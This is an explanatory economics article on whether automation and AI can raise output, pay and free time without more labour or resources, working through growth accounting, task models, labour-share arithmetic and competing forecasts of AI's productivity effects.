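# Can growth from automation raise living standards without more labour or more resources?

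## What the question asks: output per hour, pay, free time and resources

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks people used to do. Spinning and weaving machines took over the work of artisans in the Industrial Revolution, tractors and combine harvesters replaced most farm hands, and software now does a growing share of office work. Economists study automation as a source of growth because it raises output per hour of work. An economy that produces more per hour can grow even if its workforce, working week and use of energy and materials stay the same. Whether people then live better depends on how much output rises, how the extra income is split between workers and owners, whether people take part of the gain as free time, and whether more machines can be built and run without ever larger supplies of power and metal.

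Living standards here mean what people can consume and the free time they have to enjoy it. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population. This measure is rough because some output only replaces worn-out machines, some income goes to foreign owners, and GDP leaves out leisure. In Ireland, the extreme case, multinational firms book so much profit and intellectual property that national income adjusted for this was 57% of GDP in 2024, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

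### What goes into output

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. To see what can raise it, write output as a function of technology and inputs:

$$Y = A \cdot F(K, L, R)$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, software), $L$ is hours of labour and $R$ is resources, meaning energy and materials. $A$ is technology in a broad sense: how much output a given bundle of inputs yields. Growth accounting, which the economist Robert Solow set out in 1957 for capital and labour, turns this into growth rates:

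$$g_Y = g_A + s_K g_K + s_L g_L + s_R g_R$$

Each $g$ is a yearly growth rate. Each $s$ is the share of total cost that goes to that input, and the shares add up to 1. The term $g_A$ is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP (the OECD calls it multifactor productivity). Statisticians measure the other terms and call the remainder TFP growth, so it includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and measurement error as well as inventions. The method also assumes that markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output, and that doubling every input doubles output, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

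If labour and resources stay constant, $g_L$ and $g_R$ are zero, and $g_Y = g_A + s_K g_K$. Output can still grow through better technology or more capital. Economists call an increase in capital per hour worked capital deepening.

Machines are made of materials and run on power, so $K$ can grow on a fixed $R$ only if each new unit of capital needs less of both. That is somewhat plausible, because measured capital includes assets that contain little material. US business capital grew 2.7% in 2024, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Software, research and other intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of that growth, and equipment contributed 0.5. But software still needs servers, which use electricity.

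The headline productivity figures leave out $R$ because they measure output as value added, which is sales minus purchases of energy, materials and services. Only capital and labour remain as inputs, so a country growing by extracting its minerals faster can appear to be becoming more efficient. OECD's *Environmentally Adjusted Multifactor Productivity* corrects for this by adding natural resources as an input and pollution as an unwanted output. A rise in ordinary TFP therefore doesn't prove that an economy grew without using more resources.

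### Why automation is not the same as TFP growth

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) uses a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. For a shirt, these include design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Automation moves tasks from people to machines.

A hypothetical workshop shows how growth in output per hour differs from TFP growth. It makes 100 shirts a day with 200 hours of labour at $20 an hour, and half of those hours go on sewing. The owner then replaces the sewers, who cost $2,000 a day, with rented machines that do all the sewing for $1,900 a day, including power. Output per hour doubles, from half a shirt to one shirt. But the daily cost, ignoring cloth, falls only from $4,000 to $3,900, so TFP rises by only 2.6%. The rest of the doubling comes from capital deepening, because the workshop now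 depends on machines that someone has to build and power. If the machines had cost $500 a day, output per hour would still have doubled, but TFP would have risen by 60%.

Automation can be extensive while total factor productivity (TFP) hardly changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this can happen when machines are only slightly better than the workers they replace, especially where those workers were low-paid. TFP can also rise without automation, for instance when a firm reorganises its warehouse.

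National figures don't separate automation from other sources of growth in output per hour. US output per hour grew 2.2% a year between 2019 and 2025 in the private nonfarm business sector. BLS attributes 0.9 percentage points of that to capital deepening, 0.3 to a more skilled and experienced workforce and 1.0 to total factor productivity (TFP). A new robot adds to capital deepening through its cost and to TFP through any savings beyond that cost. A new lorry for an existing driver also adds to capital deepening, although it doesn't automate any work.

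### Growth with little extra labour: the United States since 2019

Little of the output growth in the current US business cycle has come from extra work. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), nonfarm business output grew 2.7% a year between the last quarter of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked grew 0.4% a year. Output per hour therefore grew 2.3% a year.

That is well above the 1.5% a year of the 2007–19 cycle, but almost exactly the 2.2% average since 1947, so it is more a return to normal than a take-off. The figure also changes with revisions. In March 2026 the BLS raised its estimate for the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, mostly because it had found fewer hours worked. Most rich countries have seen no comparable growth. In 2024 extra labour was the main source of GDP growth in 18 of the 21 countries for which the OECD has the breakdown, and TFP fell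 in 14 of them.

It is hard to tell how much of the US figure comes from automation. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) describes the American numbers as an early and tentative sign that artificial intelligence is raising productivity, perhaps through investment in the equipment it needs. It also lists other possible causes, including the rush to digital tools during the pandemic and the end of labour hoarding (keeping more staff than current orders require). Whatever the cause, the US cycle shows that a large economy can produce a fifth more with nearly the same hours of work.

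### From output to pay

The labour share is the fraction of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7% in US nonfarm business, the lowest in a BLS series that starts in 1947. The rest of output, the capital share, goes to owners as profit, interest and rent, though some of it only replaces worn-out equipment or pays taxes on production.

The link between productivity and pay follows from the definition. Let $w$ be the average hourly wage, in units of output. Total pay is $wL$, so the labour share is $\lambda = wL/Y$. Rearranging gives

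$$w = \lambda \times \frac{Y}{L}$$

or, in words, the average real wage equals the labour share times output per hour. In the shirt workshop, labour first received everything, and an hour's wage bought half a shirt. Afterwards labour receives $2,000 out of $3,900, or 51%, of an output of one shirt per hour, so the wage buys 0.51 of a shirt. Output per hour has doubled and pay per hour has gone up 2.6%. (The sewers who lost their jobs have vanished from the sum. The identity covers only hours that somebody still works.)

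At the US growth rate of 2.3% a year, output per hour rises by 25.5% in ten years, since $1.023^{10} \approx 1.255$. If the labour share stays constant, the average wage also rises by 25.5%. If the share falls from 58% to 53% over the same period, the wage rises by a factor of $1.255 \times 53/58 \approx 1.147$, which is 14.7%, or 1.4% a year. That is more than half of the rise workers would have had with a constant share. With the same drop in the share, the average wage would fall only if output per hour grew more slowly than 0.9% a year.

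The calculation wrongly assumes that the labour share and output per hour move separately. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the same identity and stress that a technology can lower the share and raise output per hour at the same time, so pay may rise as the share falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo agree, but in their model pay may also fall if machines displace many workers and cut costs only slightly. Whether pay rises or falls is a question of fact that the identity can't settle.

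It is also a statement about an average, so a software engineer's pay can double while a clerk's falls. And it adjusts wages for the prices of everything the economy produces, whereas workers buy consumer goods, whose prices can rise faster. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US nonfarm business rose 2.4%, and real hourly compensation, which BLS adjusts for consumer prices, rose 0.7%. A single year is weak evidence about the long run.

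### How easily machines replace people

How the labour share changes as capital accumulates depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. This is the percentage by which firms raise capital per hour of labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. Capital and labour are gross complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell uses hammers and hands as an example of an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, and the more hammers there are, the more valuable hands become. Ticket machines at a railway station are an example above 1. The station can add a second and a third without hiring another clerk, and each sells tickets as well as the first did as long as passengers are queuing.

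The dividing line is $\sigma = 1$ because, as capital per hour rises, capital's share of income falls when $\sigma$ is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. In a competitive economy with a constant $\sigma$, a 1% rise in capital per hour changes the ratio of capital income to labour income by $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ per cent. Suppose capital owners begin with 40% of income and capital per hour doubles. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the return on each machine drops so far that the owners' share falls to 25%. With $\sigma = 2$ it rises to about 49%, and with $\sigma = 1$ it stays at 40%. $\sigma$ also determines how long capital deepening can keep output growing with a fixed labour force. Below 1, the weight $s_K$ in the growth equation shrinks as machines accumulate, and so does the extra output. Above 1, the weight rises, and accumulation can in principle sustain growth by itself.

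Autor and Kausik report that published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and their own estimate for the United States is 0.92. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, puts most estimates well below 1. These estimates describe how firms combined capital and labour when most equipment needed an operator. Trammell argues that sufficiently capable robots will push the figure above 1.

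Automation can lower the labour share even when the elasticity is low. The calculation above holds the technology fixed and adds more of the same machines, whereas automation changes which tasks machines can do. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, that change lowers the labour share of the industry where it happens, whatever the value of $\sigma$. They argue that new tasks for people have offset this effect in the past.

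### Taking the gain as time

Income per person splits into two factors:

$$\frac{Y}{N} = \frac{Y}{L} \times \frac{L}{N}$$

where $N$ is the population, $Y/L$ is output per hour and $L/N$ is hours worked per person. A rise in the first factor can go into income, with hours unchanged, or into free time, with income unchanged, or into some mixture. If output per hour rises by 25.5% over ten years, a country can have 25.5% more income for the same work, or the same income for a fifth less work. A 40-hour week would come down to just under 32 hours.

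How much free time an employee can gain without losing pay depends on the hourly wage. If the labour share falls as in the example above and the hourly wage rises by only 14.7%, the employee can earn the same weekly pay in about 35 hours. A falling labour share therefore reduces the free time workers can gain, as well as their potential income.

Hours per person also depend on the share of people who are of working age and the share of those who have jobs. An ageing population lowers $L/N$ without anyone choosing more leisure. Unemployment also lowers it, but few people would count that as a gain in free time.

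### Growing on a fixed resource base

Economists call decoupling relative when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute when resource use falls while output grows. When output grows 3% a year, decoupling is relative if energy use grows 1% and absolute if it falls 1%. Growth "without more resources" is the boundary between the two, where resource use stays flat. If output grows at the recent US rate of 2.7% a year, this requires the resources used per unit of output to fall by about 2.6% a year.

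Greater efficiency doesn't automatically reduce resource use. When a machine needs less power for a task, the task becomes cheaper and people may want more of it. This rebound effect can cancel part of the energy saving, or in principle all of it.

Absolute decoupling does occur for some environmental pressures. In 33 of the 49 countries that the OECD examined, emissions of greenhouse gases and air pollutants fell between 1996 and 2018 while GDP grew. But lower emissions do not necessarily mean lower use of energy or materials. A country can cut emissions by switching from coal to gas without using less energy. National accounts can also miss the resources behind a service when its servers are in another country, as is increasingly the case with artificial intelligence.

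### Four views

Some economists expect pay to rise with output because they think automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and raises output per hour by enough to outweigh any fall in the labour share.

Others doubt the size of the gain. The OECD reports that Acemoglu predicts artificial intelligence will add roughly 0.12 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years, while the OECD's own estimates for the largest rich economies are 0.2 to 1.3 points. Compounded over the decade, Acemoglu's estimate would raise output per hour by about 1%, and the OECD's by as much as 14%.

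Trammell and Patel think that under full automation the gains will be large and will go to the owners of capital. Ownership is already concentrated. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold 59% of wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3%, as Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, noted in a speech (Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

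The remaining view is that resources set the limit. People who hold this view doubt that output can keep growing for long on a fixed supply of energy and materials, however few workers are needed.

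## The case that automation raises pay as it raises output

Economists who expect automation to raise pay think it raises output per hour by more than it lowers the labour share, and that new kinds of work later restore some of that share. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model is useful for checking this because optimists and pessimists both use it and disagree mainly about the size of its terms.

### What happens when a machine takes over a task

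At first automation lowers workers' income. The people who did the automated task have to look for work in the tasks that remain, and a smaller share of income goes to wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Jobs can disappear quickly. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T moved one American city after another to mechanical switching, and employment of local telephone operators fell by 50 to 80% within a decade (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*).

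The productivity effect of automation raises demand for labour. Firms adopt a machine because it is cheaper, so their costs and prices fall. Customers can then buy more of everything, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo add two effects that also help workers. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest in more of it, and the extra machines raise demand for labour in the remaining tasks. Engineers also improve machines already in use, which raises output without automating any more tasks.

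The last effect comes from new tasks, such as maintaining wind turbines, in which people have an advantage over machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it the reinstatement effect because it restores labour to production. In their model it always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour.

Restrepo reviews the empirical literature and finds wide qualitative support for the displacement effect and for task models generally. The change in pay depends on how the effects compare in size.

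### A hundred tasks

Suppose that output is the geometric mean of the amounts done of 100 tasks, of which people do 60 and machines do 40. Firms then always spend 1% of their costs on each task, so the labour share is 60%. The number of workers and the stock of machines are fixed, and everyone who loses a task finds work in another.

Now someone invents a machine for one of the 60 human tasks. The labour share drops to 59%, which by itself lowers the average wage by 1.7%. But if the machine does the task for half of what people cost, firms get twice as much of it for the same money, and output is multiplied by $2^{1/100}$, a rise of 0.7%. On balance the average wage falls by about 1%. If the machine costs only a tenth as much as people, output rises by 2.3% and the average wage by 0.6%.

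In general, with $c_L$ for the cost of having people do the task and $c_K$ for the cost of having the machine do it, the change in the wage is approximately

$$\Delta \ln w \approx \frac{1}{100}\left(\ln\frac{c_L}{c_K} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. The wage rises only if $\ln(c_L/c_K)$ exceeds $1/\lambda$. With a labour share of 60%, $1/\lambda \approx 1.67$, so the machine must do the task for less than about 19% of what it costs to have people do it.

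Automation raises the average wage only if the machine costs less than 19% of what people cost. A firm will buy the machine if it saves anything at all, so one that costs between 19% and 100% as much as people is profitable but lowers the average wage. The condition gets harder to meet as the labour share falls. At 52.7%, the latest US figure for nonfarm business, the machine must cost less than 15% of what people cost.

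### When the stock of machines can grow

Much of this gloomy result comes from holding the stock of machines fixed. In the half-cost example, owners receive 41% of a slightly larger output from the same machines, so the return on each machine rises by about 3%. Higher returns attract investment, so suppose people keep adding machines until the return, and with it the price of hiring a machine, falls back to where it started.

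Firms then save money on one task and pay the same as before for machines. Competition for workers drives wages up until costs again equal prices. Wages make up 60% of costs, so a saving of 0.69% of costs allows a rise in wages of $0.69/0.6$, or about 1.2%. In general

$$\Delta \ln w \approx \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{c_L}{c_K}$$

This is positive whenever the machine is even slightly cheaper than people. The table compares the two cases for one task out of 100 and a labour share of 60%.

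| Machine's cost as a share of the human cost | Change in average wage, fixed stock of machines | Change in average wage after the stock has grown |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.6% | +0.2% |
| 50% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| 20% | −0.1% | +2.7% |
| 10% | +0.6% | +3.8% |

This is probably the best argument that automation raises pay, and it doesn't depend on tasks having equal weights. It relies on competition, constant returns to scale, a single kind of labour that production still requires, and a rental price of machines that returns to its old level.

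The last condition is the main concern. In the half-cost example, wages rise by 1.2% only after the stock of machines has grown by 5.3%, which may take many years. Building and powering those machines also takes energy and materials. If these are scarce, the hire price stays up and the outcome moves back towards the middle column. Even in the good case, wages rise less than half as much as output per hour, which rises by 2.8%.

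Improving existing machines is better for workers. If the machines in all 40 automated tasks become 10% more productive, output rises by 3.9% even with a fixed stock of machines. The labour share stays at 60%, so the wage also rises by 3.9%.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models artificial intelligence (AI) as a separate kind of capital that firms accumulate alongside ordinary machines. In the model, AI replaces labour in some tasks, but better AI raises the economy-wide wage unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds a threshold. Yango puts that threshold well above standard empirical estimates of the elasticity, though those estimates are for earlier kinds of equipment. AI capital is accumulating fast, and Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025.

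### The labour share that maximises wages

Autor and Kausik make the stronger claim that a fall in the labour share would raise average wages even if capital per hour stayed the same.

They begin with a theorem. Let $k = K/L$ be capital per hour worked. With constant returns to scale, doubling capital and labour doubles output, so output per hour depends only on $k$ and on the technology in use, which they index by its labour share $\lambda$. The wage is then

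$$w = \lambda \times y(k, \lambda)$$

where $y$ is output per hour. A higher share gives workers a bigger slice, but if it means using less productive technology it also shrinks the output they share. The slice and the output balance where

$$\lambda = -\frac{1}{\partial \ln y/\partial \lambda}$$

Once $k$ is given, the only unknown in this equation is $\lambda$, so the share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour. Autor and Kausik assume, rather than prove, that the equation has at least one solution strictly between 0 and 1. They also assume that output satisfies a curvature condition in that range, and from these assumptions they prove that wages have a single peak. When the labour share is above the peak, a technology that lowers it raises the wage.

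The condition is the same as for the hundred tasks, where lowering the labour share by one percentage point raises output by $\ln(c_L/c_K)$ per cent, so the wage peaks where $\ln(c_L/c_K) = 1/\lambda$. Data are needed to tell whether actual labour shares are above the share at which the wage peaks.

Autor and Kausik fit a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution to data on output, hours, capital, labour's share of income and total factor productivity. The data cover the United States from 1954 to 2019, and Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. In all twelve countries, they find that a lower labour share would raise the average wage, with the smallest effect in Italy and the largest in Denmark. For the United States, where they have the most data, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise the average wage by 2.4%.

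They then use this response to break down past wage growth. In the United States, TFP and capital deepening account for most of it, and the falling labour share for about 16%. In the other countries, the labour share rose by an average of 0.06% a year, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

Autor and Kausik point out some of the limits. The result concerns the average wage, so pay may fall in some sectors and inequality may grow. It also assumes a competitive economy in which the share falls because of innovation or capital accumulation. If the share falls because firms gain market power, or because competition policy fails, they expect wages to fall directly, with no gain in productivity to offset the loss. Several studies they cite attribute at least part of the recent decline to market power, and that part can't have raised wages in the way the 16% figure implies.

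A more serious problem is that the estimate depends on the units in which capital is measured. This is easiest to see when the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, close to their US estimate. Output per hour is then

$$y = A\,k^{1-\lambda}$$

If $A$ stays fixed while the labour share $\lambda$ changes, a 1% rise in the share changes the wage by $1 - \lambda \ln k$ per cent. Their US result implies that capital per hour worked, $k$, is roughly \$180. With a labour share of 62% and $\ln 180 \approx 5.2$, the formula gives $1 - 0.62 \times 5.2 \approx -2.2$, so a 1% fall in the share raises the wage by about 2.2%, much as they report.

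If we count the same capital in thousands of dollars, it becomes 0.18 per hour, $\ln 0.18 \approx -1.7$, and the formula gives about $+2.1$. A 1% fall in the share now *lowers* the wage by 2.1%, although only the unit of measurement has changed. Fitting the production function again in the new units wouldn't easily fix this, because the sign would flip back only if the elasticity of substitution came out below about 0.1, far outside the usual range of estimates.

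The problem comes from holding TFP fixed while the labour share varies. In this function the units of $A$ change with $\lambda$, so the meaning of "the same TFP at a different labour share" depends on whether the data are in dollars or thousands of dollars. Converting yen and kronor into euros, as Autor and Kausik do, makes the countries comparable, but the result still depends on the unit chosen. So does the 16%, because it comes from multiplying the yearly fall in the share by the same response. With data in thousands of dollars, the falling share would appear to slow wage growth.

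The estimate also looks suspiciously large. If the wage rises by 2.4% when the labour share falls by 1%, output must rise by 3.4%. At a labour share of 62%, that is about 5.5% for each percentage point the share falls. In the economy with a hundred tasks, a gain of that size from automating one task would mean people cost about 240 times as much as the machine. Competitive firms would have brought in the machine long before the gap grew so wide.

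The theorem holds, but the estimates don't show that labour shares in the twelve countries are too high. Showing that would require knowing how much cheaper machines are in the tasks they take over, and that figure is an assumption built into the fitted function.

### New tasks for people

New tasks can keep pay rising even if these cost conditions aren't met. If machines take over one of the hundred tasks, and a new task that people do better replaces another machine task, the labour share stays at 60%. In the half-cost example, the wage then rises by at least 0.7%, the full productivity gain, even with a fixed stock of machines.

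Acemoglu and Restrepo think that automation and the invention of new tasks tend to balance. In a 2018 article, summarised in the online bibliography For Work / Against Work, they argue that automation makes labour cheaper to use, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent new tasks. The balance fails if capital becomes cheap enough relative to labour for machines to take over every task. Even when it holds, they expect inequality to rise while the economy adjusts.

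There is good evidence that new work appears. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on their forms and adds a title when enough people report it. It added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index in *New Frontiers* and estimated that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

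The 60% is an estimate, since the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If a tenth of the titles in an occupation were new, the method assumed that a tenth of its workers held them. Autor and the same three colleagues have since gained access to what individual respondents wrote, which let them count people directly. They found that 18.3% of workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have put that share at about one in three, so the 60% is probably too high as well. They used a cautious matching rule for classifying jobs as new, so the true share may be somewhat above 18.3%.

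*New Frontiers* tested whether automation itself produces the new work by comparing the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. It classed patents as automating if they resembled the tasks workers perform, and as augmenting if they resembled what the occupation produces. For example, a patent for an automatic mail-processing machine is automating for mail handlers, and one for a method of strengthening fingernails is augmenting for nail technicians. Occupations with 10% more exposure to augmenting patents gained about 2% more new job titles over a decade. Automating patents had no clear effect on new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations exposed to them. To check that the link was causal, the paper used only the variation in patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier.

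This counts against the idea that each automated task leads to a new one in similar work. It doesn't refute Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument, which is about the whole economy. Cheaper mail handling may leave people with more money to spend on conferences and drama therapy, and that effect wouldn't show up in a comparison between occupations. Demand does seem to matter. Autor and colleagues found that new job titles appeared more slowly in occupations exposed to competition from Chinese imports, and faster in those that gained customers as the population's age structure changed.

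New work also pays slightly better. People in new jobs earn about 17% more than other workers in the 2011–23 data, mostly because new titles are common in well-paid occupations. Autor and colleagues found a premium of only 1.8% when they compared people with the same education, age and other characteristics in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was 3.8% for titles linked to a new technology and 1.0% for others. Titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid nearly 5% more than jobs that existed in 1970, while those from the 1970s paid no more. That fits the researchers' view that new work pays well while the skill is scarce, although the newest jobs may simply be better ones.

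A 1.8% premium for 18% of workers adds only about 0.3% to average pay. So if new work has held wages up, it has mostly done so by sustaining demand for labour in general, which counts of job titles don't measure.

New work hasn't gone to the same people as the old. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, for workers without a degree, in low-paid personal and health services. Young, educated and urban workers are the most likely to do it.

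It isn't clear whether new tasks are arriving more slowly than before. In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from industry data that displacement had sped up and reinstatement had weakened over the previous three decades. In *New Frontiers*, the effect of augmenting patents on new titles is also smaller after 1980 than before, though the earlier figure is less certain. The direct counts look steadier. In 1950, 7.2% of workers were in jobs introduced over the previous two decades, about the same rate per decade as the 18.3% in jobs introduced since 1970. Autor and colleagues warn against reading much into that similarity, because employment in a new job takes time to build up and some new jobs disappear.

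## The case that the gains are small or slow

Whether automation raises pay depends heavily on how much cheaper machines are than people. Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, thinks the savings are often very small. Other economists expect large savings on some tasks but doubt these can speed up the whole economy quickly.

### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it displaces workers but saves little. In the economy of a hundred tasks, a machine that costs 90% as much as the people it replaces is so-so. It replaces a sixtieth of all human work but raises output by only 0.1%, too little to stop the average wage from falling at first. Self-checkout tills may be another example, since customers now do much of the scanning that cashiers used to do.

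In an MIT Sloan article, Acemoglu's example of so-so automation is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its Californian assembly plant. The machines caused delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted that the attempt was a mistake. But firms usually get rid of machines that lose them money. So-so automation is more likely to last where the machine saves the owner a little money, because no manager has a reason to reverse it.

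### Tasks times savings

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu turned this scepticism into a forecast for AI, using a rule that goes back to the economist Charles Hulten:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

The saving from automation is roughly the share of total cost that firms spend on the affected tasks, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects tasks that make up 5% of total cost and makes them 15% cheaper, the economy can make the same output for 0.75% less. If it affects 40% and halves their cost, the saving is 20%. The rule is an approximation that works best for small changes. A 20% saving allows 25% more output from the same inputs, since $1/0.8 = 1.25$. Optimists and pessimists can both accept the rule, so their dispute is about the numbers that go into it.

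MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares three sets of numbers, from Acemoglu, from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). The last set comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that works through modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030.

| Forecast | Tasks AI could affect | Part of those that firms automate | Saving on labour cost | Labour's share of cost | TFP gain |
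|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 10 years | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, 10 years | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 6 years | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 6 years | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 6 years | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% |

Multiplying across a row gives the gain. For the three scenarios, the product is too low because Korinek and colleagues multiply by the logarithm of the cost reduction, which is larger than the percentage. The calculation includes labour's share because AI saves only the labour part of a task's cost. None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply, so their result is ten times his.

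GDP rises by more than TFP because cheaper production attracts investment in more machines. In the three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

### How well the low forecast has aged

Acemoglu's inputs describe early models, and AI has become far more capable since. The 27% saving comes from two studies, one of people writing with an early version of ChatGPT and one of a customer-service assistant built on the older GPT-3. The 20% comes from researchers' 2023 ratings of tasks. The 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, which isn't the kind of AI that most offices now use.

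In June 2026 Acemoglu still forecast a TFP gain of about 0.55% over ten years, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1 to 1.5% higher, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. The TFP figure is lower than the 0.66% in the table because most of the experiments tested AI on easy tasks, and Acemoglu expects smaller savings on hard ones. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

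Some public forecasts are about as low. Fortune (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model expects 0.1 to 0.2 points. These forecasts aren't wholly independent of Acemoglu's work, since Penn Wharton's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) takes its two factors, the share of activity affected and the cost saving, from his framework. Barr's *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, the top of which would match the internet boom of the late 1990s.

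Newer evidence on what models can do raises the estimated cost saving, but not always by as much as it seems. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects from its own experiments that AI will raise productivity on exposed tasks by 175%, and gets a gain of 20% over the decade by multiplying $0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57$. But the formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each item by 64%, and using that figure lowers the gain to about 7%. If firms then automate only 23% of the exposed tasks, as in Acemoglu's forecast, it falls to about 1.7%. Better models would therefore raise the gain far above that low forecast only if firms also used them for many more tasks.

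Another objection is that the rule counts only savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important channels. Faster research is the obvious candidate. Barr thinks the largest benefits could come from it, but that they may take time. Acemoglu agrees that AI could do more by enabling people to offer new services than by speeding up old ones, and gives podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news, as an example of a new service.

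People who expect rapid progress in AI don't necessarily expect rapid economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with good track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of only 2.5% a year. Experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

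### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

Some work is very hard to speed up. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying concerts, schooling and nursing anyway, these take up a growing share of spending, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards that of its slowest parts. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

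Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied the idea to AI with several co-authors, including Aghion. They compare production to a chain, where strengthening the strong links does little if output depends on a few weak ones. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and sit in meetings.

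For the whole economy, suppose that output needs equal parts of desk work ($x_1$) and hands-on work ($x_2$), with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, so that neither replaces the other easily. Output is then

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/x_1 + 1/x_2}$$

There are 100 workers, 50 doing desk work and 50 doing hands-on work, and each does one unit of work a day, so output is 50. Now AI makes desk work free and unlimited. The term $1/x_1$ drops to zero, and output doubles to $2 \times 50 = 100$. Once the 50 desk workers have all moved to hands-on work, output is $2 \times 100 = 200$, four times the original.

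Smaller improvements in desk work have these effects:

| Productivity of desk work | Output if workers stay put | Output once workers have moved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 1.33 times | 1.37 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 2.31 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 3.31 times |
| Free and unlimited | 2 times | 4 times |

After the hundredfold improvement, only 9 of the 100 workers still do desk work. Making desk work another 10% more productive would then raise output by 0.9%, compared with 4.8% at the start. This is a small example of the cost disease, in which the work that improves becomes a smaller share of the economy. With an elasticity of 1, that share wouldn't shrink, and the hundredfold improvement would raise output tenfold.

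Still, four times the output is an enormous gain, equivalent to growth of 4.7% a year over 30 years or 9.7% a year over 15. Weak links cap output for as long as the hands-on half needs people, but how fast output approaches that cap depends on how quickly firms automate and workers change jobs. Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly and still expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to a summary of Jones's latest article on the subject by the blog Conversable Economist (2026). But Jones is also one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, and growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme one. So Jones evidently doesn't think that weak links rule out very fast growth if automation is broad and quick enough.

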